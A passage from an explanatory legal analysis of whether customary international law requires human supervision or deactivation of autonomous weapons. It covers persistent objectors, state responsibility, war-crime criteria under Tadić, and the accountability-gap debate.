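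None of the leading military powers has clearly said that customary law requires supervision or an off switch. Their record is compatible with a minimal rule on human control, but it makes it hard to argue that the stricter rules reflect the positions of the states most concerned.

If a stricter rule did form, some governments might claim exemption as persistent objectors:

- **Türkiye** has the best claim against a duty of constant supervision. It objected openly and gave legal reasons, but it would have to maintain the objection, which would be less useful against a duty of deactivation.
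- **Russia** has repeatedly opposed new restrictions and voted against the General Assembly's resolutions. Opposing a treaty is not the same as denying a customary duty, though. Its insistence on choosing the form of control could serve as an objection to compulsory supervision, but hardly to human control itself.
- **The United States** would have difficulty claiming exemption from a duty of deactivation. It launched a declaration that recommends the ability to deactivate weapons, and calling something policy does not amount to clear opposition to a legal rule.
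- **Israel** has continued to sell Harpy, but selling a weapon without explaining the legal position behind it is an ambiguous form of objection.

India's votes and China's abstentions are less useful still, because neither government made clear that it was rejecting one of these duties.

### What a customary rule would change

A customary rule would bind the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye unless they qualified as persistent objectors. None of these states is party to Additional Protocol I, and they could stay out of any new CCW protocol. If the rule also applied in civil wars, it would bind armed groups such as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

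States are responsible for what their armed forces do, so a state that broke the rule would have to stop the violation and make reparation for the harm, normally whether or not any soldier had meant to cause it. If a munition that nobody can recall destroyed a civilian weather radar today, the country that owned the radar would have to show that the attacker broke one of the existing rules on attacks, for instance by failing to take a feasible precaution. Under a strict duty of deactivation, launching the munition could itself be a breach.

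A rule requiring timely deactivation would be easier to enforce than one requiring human supervision. Investigators might find from the wreckage that a munition had no radio receiver, but they could seldom tell whether an officer had been watching a screen 40 kilometres away. The injured state might also have no court to hear its claim, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

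In the *Tadić* case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that breaking a customary rule is a war crime only if the violation of IHL is serious and international law makes individuals criminally responsible for it. For a failure to supervise or deactivate an autonomous weapon to qualify, states would have to accept that criminal responsibility as well as the duty itself. The Statute of the International Criminal Court does not list failing to supervise a weapon as a crime. An officer who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime whether or not there is a rule on supervision.

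Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic have argued that an obligation of meaningful human control would close the "accountability gap" for autonomous weapons. Crootof disagrees, because a trained and well-informed operator might deploy a thoroughly tested weapon that then behaves unexpectedly and seriously violates IHL. The person in control would be identifiable, but nobody would have acted wilfully, so in Crootof's view nobody would be criminally liable. The Yugoslavia tribunal has treated recklessness as wilful in a case about attacks on civilians, so an officer who knowingly took an outrageous risk might still face prosecution. For the other cases, Crootof proposes "war torts", a separate system under which states would compensate victims of serious violations even if no individual had committed a crime.
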